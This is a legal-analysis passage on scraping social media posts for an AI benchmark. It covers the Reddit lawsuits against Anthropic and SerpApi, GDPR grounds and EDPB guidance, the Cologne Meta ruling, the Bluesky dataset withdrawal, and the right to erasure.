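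The outcome of Reddit's case against Anthropic could depend on whether its claims are treated as contract or copyright claims. AI companies have relied on fair use when authors sued them over books, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract.

Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court on 30 March 2026. She accepted that Reddit's content was the kind of work that copyright covers, but found an extra element in every claim. In the contract claim, the extra element was the User Agreement's limits on how people may access the site, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. In the unjust enrichment claim, Thompson pointed to allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented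 what it was doing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026).

The interference claim was based on users' privacy. Reddit said it had promised users control over their content, and that Anthropic made this promise harder to keep by training on their posts without any way to respect deletions. Thompson considered such privacy promises unrelated to the rights to copy and distribute.

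Her order decided only which court would hear the case. Some of its wording sounds more final, such as her finding that the two companies were "contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement". But she was working from Reddit's allegations, and Rijo reports that Anthropic's lawyer had told her at the hearing that the contract was only "an allegation of a bargain". She also had to send the case back if she had any doubt that it belonged in federal court, so the order required less certainty about preemption than a final ruling for Reddit would.

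Anthropic has since raised preemption as an ordinary defence in the state court by filing a demurrer, which asks a judge to reject claims that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on the demurrer on 12 August 2026. When Rijo wrote about the case in late September, Anthropic had not yet been required to answer Reddit's allegations on the merits.

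### Reddit v. SerpApi

Reddit's New York case concerns extracts from Reddit posts that appear in Google's search results. Google uses a system called SearchGuard, which includes CAPTCHA puzzles, to keep bots from collecting those results. Reddit alleged that SerpApi sold a tool that got past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and that Perplexity used it to gather Reddit extracts for its answers.

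Reddit relied mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a federal law that forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Section 301 does not preempt DMCA claims because the DMCA is federal law. A platform also does not have to own the works to sue. The DMCA lets "any person injured" sue, and Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners qualify, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*.

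On 31 July 2026, Engelmayer let most of the DMCA claims go ahead. He dismissed the state claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition as preempted because both were essentially about unauthorised copying, and getting past SearchGuard did not change that. He kept a claim that the defendants had conspired to break the DMCA.

The judge gave weight to deletion when deciding whether Reddit had suffered the kind of harm that entitles a company to sue. He found that Reddit's delete button helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction, trauma and mental health, so scrapers who bypass it could damage Reddit's reputation. But he recognised an injury to Reddit, not to its users. The user quiet_heron was not a party to the case, and the ruling does not give him a right to have every copy of his post destroyed.

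The DMCA doesn't protect every measure against bots. In December 2025, another New York judge ruled in Ziff Davis v. OpenAI that a crawler that ignores robots.txt doesn't break the DMCA's rule on bypassing (Sookman, 2025). A bot can read a robots.txt file and carry on, whereas SearchGuard is designed to stop bots. The platform's contracts matter too. A California federal court dismissed Google's own DMCA claims against SerpApi because Google had not described the terms of its licences. Engelmayer treated Reddit's case differently because Reddit had set out the restrictions in its agreement with Google.

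### Why the two Reddit rulings differ

| Reddit's claim | Against Anthropic (California, March 2026) | Against SerpApi and Perplexity (New York, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Not preempted | Not raised |
| Interference with contracts | Not preempted | Not raised |
| Trespass to servers | Not preempted | Not raised |
| Unjust enrichment | Not preempted | Preempted |
| Unfair competition | Not preempted | Preempted |
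| Conspiracy | Not raised | Not preempted |
| Bypassing access controls (DMCA) | Not raised | Mostly allowed to proceed |

Some of the difference comes from the facts. Anthropic's bots allegedly visited Reddit's servers, against Reddit's terms and after Anthropic had said they had stopped, while SerpApi's tool visited Google's servers. In New York, Reddit wasn't suing over breach of contract or an overloaded server, so its state-law claims looked much more like complaints about copying.

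The judges also had different decisions to make. Thompson only had to decide whether the case clearly belonged in federal court, while Engelmayer had to decide whether each claim could continue.

Thompson and Engelmayer also seem to disagree about the law, at least on unjust enrichment. Reddit told both judges that a company had bypassed technical barriers and profited from its content. Thompson counted the bypassing as part of the extra element, but Engelmayer did not. Ziff Davis supports Engelmayer's view, since the judge there also found an unjust enrichment claim about training language models preempted. A platform with a choice would probably rather bring an unjust enrichment claim in California, though Kahn could still disagree with Thompson.

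### Whether these lawsuits close the open web

In Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick argued that the New York case threatened search engines and archives as well as AI companies. He believes an open web must be open to programs too. He objected that Reddit was suing over posts it held no copyright in, after selling Google access to them. He added that Perplexity, like a search engine, usually links to the posts it draws on. SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, similarly complained in a company statement (2026) that people had posted freely and Reddit now wanted to profit from their posts.

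Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, had justified the earlier suit against Anthropic by citing the interests of Reddit's users. In a June 2025 statement quoted by O'Brien, he said AI companies should not be able to take people's content "without clear limitations on how they can use that data". He argued that licences let Reddit enforce its users' right to delete.

Engelmayer's ruling has weakened Masnick's point about ownership. Reddit can sue under the DMCA for posts that belong to its users, and it also holds copyright in tens of thousands of posts and comments. But Masnick's practical worry remains, because archives that preserve public pages for historians also collect them with bots. If every site could put a CAPTCHA in front of its public pages and sue whoever got past it, an archive would need permission from each site.

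Lee is right that a scraper without a licence gets no deletion notices. Reddit is suing partly out of concern for its users, but it also wants compensation for the licence fees it says it lost. Users who would be happy to see their posts in an archive, or unhappy to see them in Google's models, have no say in either lawsuit.

### What the rulings mean for a university, a company and a downloader

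The Bright Data ruling is of limited help to the researcher's university. If X sued in California over copies of public posts, the university could argue, as Bright Data did, that copyright law preempts the claim. But Alsup's reasoning would not oblige X to keep the researcher's API account open. Preemption is also a rule about American federal and state law, so it would be no defence in a European court applying its own law. If Reddit sued, the university would also have to answer Thompson's reasoning that limits on how people access a site are separate from copyright. Scraping Reddit without an account might avoid the developer terms, but it would expose the university to the claims that Anthropic now faces.

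A company that scrapes posts to train a model has more at stake, because it takes far more of them and a platform can claim lost licence fees. In California, it could face contract and trespass claims, and fair use is not a defence to either. In New York, it could face a DMCA claim if its bots get past a system like SearchGuard. Hiring someone else to do the scraping may not protect it. Although the tool was SerpApi's, Engelmayer allowed the claim that Perplexity had itself bypassed SearchGuard, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the searches.

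Someone who only downloads the researcher's finished file doesn't run searches or bypass a barrier, so that reasoning doesn't clearly apply to them. Engelmayer also dismissed a separate DMCA claim because SearchGuard controls access to posts, not what people do with them afterwards. A downloader with no Reddit account could reasonably argue that they never had a contract with Reddit. But if they republished quiet_heron's post, they could still be infringing his copyright, even if Reddit had lost its own claims.

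## Using posts without asking: legal grounds and users' expectations

Even if no platform could sue the researcher, she would still need a legal ground under the GDPR for using other people's posts. Consent is one of six grounds listed in Article 6. Because some of the posts are about illness, she also needs an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data. She normally has to tell people that she has their data.

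The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, published two relevant drafts in 2026. *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* is for anyone doing genuine research, whether at a university or a company. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* applies only to private organisations that scrape data to train generative AI, but researchers face many of the same tests. Public comment on the research draft closed on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines*, and the EDPB took comments on the scraping draft until 30 October. The final versions may differ.

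### Why accepting the terms is not consent

When quiet_heron opened his account, he made a contract with Reddit. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. He had never heard of the researcher or her benchmark, so agreeing to Reddit's terms can't have been specific or informed consent to her use of his posts. The GDPR also requires that he be able to withdraw consent as easily as he gave it, but the licence in Reddit's terms is irrevocable.

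The European Data Protection Board says that people who put their data on an open web page have not, by doing so, consented to others scraping it for a particular purpose. It says a website's lack of a robots.txt file doesn't count as consent either.

The researcher could ask every author for permission. If one in ten agreed, she would have 4,000 posts instead of 40,000, and the people with the most painful problems might be the least likely to reply. A university ethics committee may still want participants' agreement, but the EDPB treats that agreement as separate from GDPR consent, so a form the committee accepts may not meet the GDPR's requirements.

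### The three-step test for legitimate interests

Article 6(1)(f) lets a controller use personal data without asking if it needs the data for a legitimate interest that is not outweighed by the rights and interests of the people concerned. Public authorities can't use this ground for their official tasks, so most research at public universities probably can't rely on it. We assume for now that the researcher works at a private institute.

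Her interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real. Measuring how well language models recognise what help people are asking for meets that standard. Collecting advice posts because they might be useful for AI one day is too speculative. The EDPB says that a controller can often give research significant weight, even if it is commercial.

Next, she has to show that nothing less intrusive would work as well. She could have a language model write 40,000 imaginary requests for help, but those would probably be tidier than real ones and might be easier for models to label. That gives her a good case for using real posts, but not for keeping usernames, exact posting times or the authors' other posts, since a model doesn't need them to tell a money problem from a family one. She should also leave out forums that mainly minors use, as the EDPB advises scrapers to do.

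The last step is the hardest because she has to weigh her interest against the possible effects on the people in the posts. The EDPB gives people's interests more weight when data is private or sensitive, such as financial data, and many of the posts she collected are about debt. Some users will be minors, despite Reddit's age limit. Under the research draft, controllers should also consider effects on relatives, and the sister may be the person most at risk here.

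Users' reasonable expectations also count. The EDPB accepts that someone who makes data visible to everyone is more likely to expect others to use it, but not for every purpose. In its example, users of an open content-sharing platform that does not prohibit scraping and warns them it may happen can reasonably expect AI developers to take their data. Users can't reasonably expect this on a platform that uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs to keep bots out and states that it doesn't allow the use of their data for AI development.

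Reddit resembles the second platform, because its robots.txt file bars most bots from the whole site. But Reddit sells posts to AI companies and approves academic projects, and users who read the news might know that. A researcher with Reddit's approval can reasonably argue that her project is closer to what users expect than a scraper's would be. Her argument would be stronger if Reddit told users about academic access where they write their posts, although the EDPB warns that telling people about a use doesn't by itself mean they could expect it.

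If the balance goes against the researcher, she can add safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires and weigh it again. The EDPB suggests, for example, an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins. It also describes a developer of a text-generating system who would generally pass the test. The developer uses only open sources that people have clearly made public themselves, respects copyright owners' objections to data mining, limits what the model can memorise, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. The researcher could do most of this, but quiet_heron's sister did not make anything public herself.

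The result depends on what the researcher does with the posts. Storing them securely, running models on them and publishing the scores would probably pass, because few people would see any one post and nobody would learn who wrote it. Publishing all 40,000 texts for anyone to download would be much harder to justify, since a reader could paste a sentence into a search engine and find the author's account.

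### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The best-known court decision on this ground concerns a much larger collection. Meta planned to start training AI on its European users' public posts on 27 May 2025, and a consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it. Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision* records that the court refused on 23 May, after finding no breach of the GDPR in a preliminary review.

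Meta relied on its economic interest in developing and marketing an AI product, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The court accepted that this interest prevailed even though the posts might include sensitive data and data about minors. Mondaq thought this conclusion was open to criticism. The court also noted that Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and told users they could object.

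If a company's wish to sell a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, a researcher's wish to test one should be too. But Meta already had a relationship with its users and a way to reach them, while the researcher has neither. Publishing a dataset also lets strangers read each post, which training a model doesn't, so the ruling supports the researcher's experiments more than it supports releasing the text.

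Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. Taylor Wessing reported that Ireland's data protection authority had viewed Meta's plans favourably, while Hamburg's commissioner remained critical after the judgment.

### Research in the public interest

A public university will more often rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest. An EU or member state law must give the university that task, although the law need not describe each project. The EDPB lists Finnish, French and Swedish provisions as examples, and says private bodies can also use this ground if such a law covers them.

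To benefit from the GDPR's special rules for research, the researcher must also show that her project is genuinely scientific. The EDPB presumes that it is if the project meets six conditions:

- it follows a systematic method;
- it respects the ethical standards of its field;
- its results are open to checking;
- qualified researchers work on it independently;
- it aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
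- it could contribute something new.

An academic benchmark with a research plan, an ethics review and a published paper should meet all of these. A company that tests its own customer-service model on the same posts, and tells nobody the results, would struggle to meet them.

Article 89 requires safeguards whichever legal ground the researcher uses. She should work with anonymous data if she can and pseudonymised data otherwise. Posts won't be anonymous while their wording stays searchable, but she can replace usernames with random codes and remove names and places from the text. The EDPB also suggests safeguards such as independent oversight, confidentiality agreements and secure environments that researchers use remotely without downloading the data.

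These safeguards conflict with the condition that others can check the results. The EDPB wants methods and data to be open to criticism, but says that publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only in certain fields, such as research on politicians, or with the person's consent. The researcher could partly resolve this conflict by letting journal reviewers inspect the posts on her university's computers, but that wouldn't help a team on another continent that wants to test its model next year.

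### Health and other sensitive subjects

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about a person's health, sexual orientation, political opinions and certain other subjects, unless an exception applies. A researcher needs both an exception and a legal ground under Article 6. The ban also covers information from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact, so it may apply to a post that names a medicine but no illness.

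The obvious exception for social media is Article 9(2)(e), which covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB sets a high threshold for this, based on earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. If another user writes on an advice forum that she has bipolar disorder and can't keep a job, the fact that anyone can read the post is not enough on its own. Researchers should check the platform's settings and confirm that users can post publicly only after an active choice.

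The EDPB gives the example of a private psychology institute that studies young adults' wellbeing from their social media profiles. Profiles on the platform aren't public by default, so users with public profiles chose to make them public. The institute replaces names with codes, contacts people through the platform and lets them object. In these circumstances, the institute can use their health data.

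According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the Cologne judges required less. They thought it enough that a user had shared the information in a public account or post, because an average user must know that anyone can see it and search engines can find it.

An advice forum is a borderline case under the stricter approach. The forum is plainly public and users post there deliberately, but they haven't changed any setting. Made-up usernames add a further difficulty. The woman with bipolar disorder chose to publish her story, but she may have opened a new account so that nobody would connect the story with her. The text is public, but it is less clear that she has made her own diagnosis public.

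The exception doesn't cover data about quiet_heron's sister. If his post suggests that she is dependent on alcohol, it contains health data about her that she did not publish. The EDPB says that a post by a friend or relative does not count as the person's own disclosure. But the Cologne judges thought the ban would apply to a third party's data only once that person asked for its removal from the post or the training set, though heise online reports that they weren't entirely sure.

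Their reasoning resembles a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines, which index sensitive pages without knowing what is on them. The court held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The EDPB thinks AI developers may sometimes use the same argument, but only for sensitive data that they collect incidentally despite trying to avoid it. They must also delete such data as soon as they identify it.

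The researcher can't make that argument for her "health problem" category, because she went looking for those posts and labelled them. If she dropped the category, the argument would fit better for any sensitive details left in the other posts, though the EDPB wrote its draft about training, not testing. If she keeps it, her best option is probably a national law that permits research on sensitive data, provided her country has one that covers her project. The EDPB lists provisions in Germany, Denmark and France, among others, but doesn't assess whether they are adequate. These laws must include their own safeguards.

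### Telling people that their posts are in a dataset

When a controller gets someone's personal data from a source other than that person, Article 14 requires it to tell them who holds the data, why, on what legal ground and where it came from. The researcher normally has a month to do this, or until she first shares the data with someone else, if that is sooner.

This duty also applies to her labels. The EDPB treats information that researchers derive about people as new personal data, and gives the example of a researcher who diagnoses a psychological condition from what someone has said. If she labels a post "health problem", and the label gives information about the post's author, it belongs in the notice.

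Under Article 14(5)(b) of the GDPR, she doesn't have to contact people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. She has to weigh the effort against how not knowing would affect people, taking into account how many people there are, how old the data is and what safeguards she uses. The scraping draft gives one example where the exemption applies and one where it doesn't, and her project falls between them.

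| Project | People and data | Way to contact them | Individual notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on old web pages | Thousands or millions of people, with data going back 20 years and no direct identifiers | None | Not required |
| Fine-tuning on a closed user group | 5,000 people, with data from the last two years | Full names and email addresses | Required |
| Advice benchmark | Authors of 40,000 recent posts under made-up names, and people they mention | Messages to Reddit accounts, but nothing for the people mentioned | Arguable for authors, impossible for most others |

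The number of people supports her case for the exception, but the age of the data doesn't, since the EDPB mentions datasets more than ten years old and hers is newer. She could also use a program to message the authors through Reddit, as the psychology institute did on its platform, unless Reddit's limits on bulk messages prevented it. She would be unwise to assume that a large dataset automatically qualifies for the exception. However, she can't contact people who have deleted their accounts or find quiet_heron's sister.

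Even when the exception applies, she has to publish the information. The usual place is a page on the university's website, but hardly anyone on an advice forum would see it. The EDPB suggests putting notices where the people concerned regularly go, such as schools or pharmacies, which in her case would be the forums. With the moderators' permission, she could post a notice in each forum a month before collecting anything, and leave out the posts of anyone who objected.

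The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of the web addresses that a developer scraped. For this benchmark, a full list would lead readers to the posters' accounts. Naming the forums and the collection dates would tell most people what they need to know without exposing anyone.

A team that downloads her dataset becomes a controller for its own copy and has its own duty to inform the people who wrote the posts, though it has even less contact with them than she does. The EDPB recommends that data providers and recipients cooperate, so she could publish one notice that covers her project and those of later teams, and ask each team to add its name.

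### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data is part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package that also covers AI training. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could rely on legitimate interests to train or operate AI under certain conditions.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, explicitly opposed the clause in a draft dated 15 April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. By 21 October, when they agreed the position announced in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026), they had accepted it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the new Article 88bis would let developers use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without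 consent. He points out that many already do so, but that the legal position was disputed.

In *AI*, the privacy campaign group noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that the Council would make AI companies' interests automatically override people's rights, including for data posted decades ago. The Council added references to the right to object and to controllers' existing duties, but noyb says that both would apply anyway. White describes the Council's changes more favourably, as clarifying the legal ground and the need for safeguards.

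In effect, they disagree about whether a developer would still have to weigh people's interests in each case. If so, the researcher's position would hardly change, since she already has a good argument that her purpose is legitimate. Otherwise, a company could train on every advice post it could obtain and wait for people to object.

None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen does not expect the Parliament to settle its position until February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the groups in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October. Researchers collecting posts now should base their plans on the current GDPR.

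### What users expect

Lawyers and judges often decide what users can reasonably expect without asking them. For *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users. About 61% hadn't known that researchers used public tweets, and about 65% thought researchers should not be able to use them without permission.

Respondents' answers depended on who was doing the research, what it was about and whether anyone would quote them by name. They were also less comfortable with the use of tweets they had later deleted. The sample was small and not representative of Twitter's users, and the survey was done before chatbots made AI training a subject of public debate.

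In 2025, noyb commissioned a poll of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training. The group was campaigning against Meta's plans at the time, so the result should be treated with some caution, but even if the poll greatly understated support, supporters would still be a minority.

The Cologne judges may still have been right about expectations, because people can expect a company to use their posts and dislike it anyway. As news coverage of AI training grows, users will find it harder to say that they didn't expect it, even if they object more strongly than before. A legal test based only on expectations would reward companies for making an unpopular practice familiar. The balancing test partly avoids this, because people's interest in controlling their data counts separately.

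The researcher could also ask what users expect. The EDPB suggests consulting organisations that represent the people concerned, and on an advice forum she could consult the moderators, who know its users well. They might tell her that people don't mind a study of money problems but would be upset by one that included posts about abuse.

### One million posts from Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, broadcasts all its public posts in an open feed that any program can read. In November 2024, Daniel van Strien, an employee of Hugging Face, collected one million posts from this feed. He published them for machine-learning research on Hugging Face's website, where developers share models and datasets. The dataset included each post's text and time, and a code for its author's account.

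The author codes made the dataset much less anonymous than it looked. Each Bluesky account has a code that stays the same when the user changes their username, and anyone can use it to look up the current username. A reader could therefore have grouped a person's posts by code and found their profile.

After 404 Media reported on the dataset, Bluesky users protested, and van Strien withdrew it within about a day. He apologised and accepted that he had not respected principles of transparency and consent. Other people then published larger collections, some of them apparently to provoke the users who had complained. According to 404 Media, one contained almost 300 million posts, roughly 300 times as many as van Strien's, and was not anonymised.

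Bluesky was fairly close to the first of the EDPB's two platforms, since it was open, did not try to keep bots out, and described itself as a public network. By that standard, users could reasonably have expected someone to copy their posts. Many were shocked anyway, perhaps partly because Bluesky had said earlier that month that it would not train generative AI on their posts. That promise covered Bluesky's own conduct and could not bind everyone else who read the feed.

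In March 2025, Bluesky proposed a way for users to state their wishes in a form that programs can read. Each account's public record would say whether the user allowed or refused several kinds of reuse:

- training generative AI;
- bridging, which means copying posts to other social networks;
- inclusion in bulk datasets;
- web archiving.

A user could also leave any of these undeclared. If the researcher built her benchmark from Bluesky posts, her program would read each author's record and skip anyone who had refused to be included in bulk datasets.

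Like robots.txt, this would work only if whoever was collecting the data chose to respect it. The people who published the largest datasets out of spite would presumably have ignored it. It could still matter in law, because someone who had refused in writing could hardly have expected to find their posts in a dataset, and a controller would therefore find the balancing test harder to pass. EU copyright law also lets rightsholders use machine-readable means to opt their works out of commercial data mining, but not out of mining by research organisations for scientific research.

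Bluesky published the scheme as a draft for developers to discuss, not as a setting in its app. Anyone collecting posts there should check whether accounts now carry these declarations. Researchers shouldn't treat a missing declaration as permission, because the account's owner may never have seen the option.

### Should public posts be free to study?

Researchers who think it is acceptable to use posts without asking can point out that anyone with a browser can read them. A sociologist who reads a thousand posts and reports that people argue about lending money to relatives has done nothing that an ordinary reader couldn't. If she needed everyone's permission, her sample would consist mainly of people who were happy to be studied. A researcher investigating harassment would have to ask the harassers for permission to use their posts. Strict consent rules could also leave academics worse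 off than AI companies, which can buy the same posts from the platform.

In *"But the data is already public"* (2010), Michael Zimmer made a well-known objection to the argument in the title. He examined a dataset of the Facebook profiles of about 1,700 students at an unnamed American college. The researchers had removed the names, but others soon worked out that the college was Harvard. Some of the research assistants who collected the profiles belonged to the same Facebook network as the students, so they may have copied information that the students had shared only with other people at Harvard. People outside Harvard who received the dataset would then have been able to see that information.

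A Reddit post has no such restriction, but its author may still have a particular audience in mind. quiet_heron wanted advice from a few dozen strangers that week, and his sister had no say in who would read the post. In a benchmark, the post would appear with a label among thousands of similar posts, where people who weren't looking for him could find him years later.

The arguments for studying posts without asking are convincing when researchers read posts, count them and report what they find, but they don't justify giving everyone else a copy. A sociologist studying harassment can publish her findings without republishing the posts, and withholding them doesn't let harassers block her study. Someone building a benchmark has to share the posts so that others can use it.

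## What the right to erasure requires of a dataset builder

Once the researcher shares the posts, some of the people in them may want to withdraw. Article 17 of the GDPR, also called the "right to be forgotten", lets a person demand that a controller erase their personal data "without undue delay". The person needs one of six grounds, and the controller can refuse if one of five exceptions applies.

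### The six grounds

*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) reproduces the article in full. Only some of the article's grounds for erasure are likely to help a person whose post is in the advice benchmark.

| Ground in Article 17(1) | Use against the researcher |
|---|---|
| (a) The controller no longer needs the data | Possible once the project ends |
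| (b) The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground | None, because she never relied on consent |
| (c) The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue | The usual route for an author |
| (d) The controller processed the data unlawfully | Possible, for example if she had no exception for health data |
| (e) A law requires erasure | Rare |
| (f) An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | None, because she offers no such service |

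The end of the project doesn't necessarily entitle quiet_heron to erasure under ground (a), because the EDPB accepts in its research draft that a controller may still need the data so that others can reproduce the results. He would do better to object under Article 21 for reasons specific to his situation, such as his sister having found the post. The researcher would then have to show compelling reasons that override his interests, and if she couldn't, he would be entitled to erasure under ground (c).

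Article 21(6) gives researchers more room to reject an objection if they need the data for a task in the public interest. The EDPB would let a private institute use this rule too, where its legitimate interest coincides with a public one. But the institute must show that it strictly needs the data, and the number of people in the dataset is a factor. The researcher has 40,000 posts, so she can hardly claim to need the objector's.

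His sister could use ground (d). The post contains health data about her that she didn't publish, so the researcher is holding that data unlawfully unless an exception applies. The sister wouldn't have to explain why she objects, and quiet_heron couldn't insist that his post stay in the benchmark. The researcher might satisfy both of them by cutting the words about the drinking, if nothing else in the post identified the sister.

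People who posted as children may also have a stronger claim to erasure than ground (f) suggests. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that Finland's regulator decided someone could have their personal data removed from an internet forum because they were underage when the messages appeared.

### Deleting a post is not an erasure request

When quiet_heron deletes his post on Reddit, he isn't making an Article 17 request to the researcher, and he may never have heard of the benchmark. He can also ask her to erase her copy while leaving the post on Reddit, perhaps because he still wants advice.

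The two events trigger different duties, and on X an email from a user can start two clocks at once.

| Event | Under the platform's terms | Under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The author deletes the post | X: delete the stored copy as soon as reasonably possible. Reddit: safest to follow the licensees' rule and stop using it | No request to answer, but the researcher should check whether she still has a legal ground for keeping it |
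| The platform or moderators remove the post | X: the same duty when X removes it. Reddit: safest to follow the licensees' rule | No request to answer, and little evidence of what the author wants |
| The author asks the researcher to erase it | X: act within 24 hours if the account's owner asks | Act without undue delay, reply within a month, and erase the data if a ground applies and no exception does |

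An exception in the GDPR doesn't release a dataset builder from her contract with X. If an X user asked her to delete a stored post and she had a good research reason to refuse under Article 17, the contract would still require her to delete it.

A dataset builder may have to erase a post even if nobody has asked her to. In 2024, in a case about a Budapest district council, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller's duty to erase data can arise without a request. Regulators can therefore order a controller to erase unlawfully held data even if the person concerned never asked. If the builder's legal ground for holding a post rested partly on the post being public, that ground weakens when the user deletes it, because he has shown that he no longer wants strangers to read it. The GDPR sets no timetable for checking for deletions, but a builder who never checks will find it hard to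 argue that she considered whether she could still keep deleted posts.

The EDPB found that some controllers closed a person's account but kept the data in their internal systems, wrongly believing they had complied with an erasure request.

### Whether a post identifier is personal data

A Reddit post identifier is a short string of letters and digits that reveals nothing by itself. If it weren't personal data, a researcher could publish a file containing only identifiers without having to comply with Article 17 for it.

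The best guide is the Banco Popular ruling, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The court accepted that the coded comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, but it also said that impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes it available to others who have means reasonably likely to identify the person. The data is then personal for those recipients and, indirectly, for the controller who supplied it. The court took this from a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, which identify nobody until they reach someone who can look up the owner.

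Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, draws four conditions from the judgment. Coded data is non-personal for a recipient only if the controller's safeguards prevent anyone from attributing it to a person, the recipient can't lift those safeguards, the recipient can't identify the person by other means, and the recipient doesn't pass the data to people who can. A published Reddit identifier does not meet these conditions, because anyone can put it into a web address and read the post and the username. Deloitte, by contrast, would have needed a key that the EU body kept to itself. The legal definition of personal data also mentions online identifiers.

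While a post is online, its identifier is very probably personal data, particularly beside a label such as "health problem". By the same reasoning, a list of links to people's blog posts is probably personal data too. The law doesn't forbid such lists, but it gives the bloggers rights over them, including the right to ask for erasure.

After quiet_heron deletes the post, it is less clear whether the identifier is still personal data. The court doesn't count a means of identification as reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. If nobody outside Reddit had a copy of the post, an identifier that led to an empty page might no longer identify anyone. But archives of Reddit posts circulate, and teams that downloaded the benchmark earlier may have kept the text. The court treats a person as identifiable if "it cannot be ruled out"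 that recipients have reasonable means of cross-checking. The researcher should therefore assume that the right to erasure still covers the identifier and its label.

The European Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data is unlikely to change this soon. The member states have rejected it, and Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

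### When research justifies a refusal

Under Article 17(3)(d), a controller can refuse to erase data that it needs for scientific research, to the extent that erasure is likely to make the research impossible or "seriously impair" it. The controller must also have the safeguards that Article 89 requires. The EDPB reads this as a high threshold. A controller must consider the circumstances of each request and show that it strictly needs the data.

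In the EDPB's example of a justified refusal, an institute is studying the history of a piece of open-source software. A developer who has changed his first name asks it to erase an entry that shows the old one. The institute can refuse because its research needs an accurate record of who worked on the software at each point. The advice benchmark doesn't depend on quiet_heron in that way, because another person's post about lending money would test a model just as well.

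Erasing one post would also barely change model A's score. If the builder erased a post that the model had got wrong, the score would rise from 75% to 75.002%. If the model had got the post right, the score would fall by even less. A different random sample of 40,000 posts could easily have moved the score by 0.2 points, about a hundred times as much. The EDPB likewise says that erasure requests may not seriously impair research when the controller has data on a large number of people.

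Losing 15% of the posts, or 6,000, could do more damage, depending on which posts they were. If they were a random selection, A would still score about 75% on the remaining 34,000, with only slightly more uncertainty. If they were harder than average, A's score would rise, but she could correct for that by rescoring every model on the remaining posts, if she had kept each model's answers. Rescoring wouldn't make up for losing most of a category. If 5,500 of the missing posts came from a health category of 6,000, the chance error in a model's score on health posts would grow from about half a point to about two points. That could reasonably count as serious impairment, at least for conclusions about health.

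But she would struggle to use that case against any one person. The EDPB wants controllers to assess requests individually, and the 6,000th person to ask could point out that his post was only one of the 34,001 still there. She is also unlikely to receive 6,000 erasure requests. About 70% of the organisations in the EDPB's enforcement survey received fewer than ten a year, and at ten a year it would take 600 years to reach that number. A dataset that made the news, as the Bluesky one did, could receive far more. Still, a benchmark that shrinks by 15% will usually have done so because users deleted posts on the platform, and Article 17(3)(d) does not exempt her from the platform's terms.

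The research exception suits smaller studies better. In a study of 25 people who wrote about the same rare problem, each account might matter to the result. The EDPB also mentions research on long-term trends, where a request arrives before the work is finished. Because the exception applies only "in so far as" erasure would harm the research, a researcher may have to grant part of a request. She might remove a post from the public dataset but keep it in a locked file for checking a published result, if she could show that she needed it for that purpose.

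A public university might rely on another exception, Article 17(3)(b), which covers tasks in the public interest. The EDPB says that the law behind the task should clearly identify the area of research, so a general duty to carry out research may not be enough. Article 89(2) of the GDPR lets countries limit several rights for research through national law, including the right to object, but not the right to erasure.

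If the researcher expects to refuse some requests, she should tell people so in her privacy notice.

### Telling others who have the data

When a researcher erases a person's data, Article 19 also requires her to notify each recipient she disclosed it to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, she must say who the recipients are.

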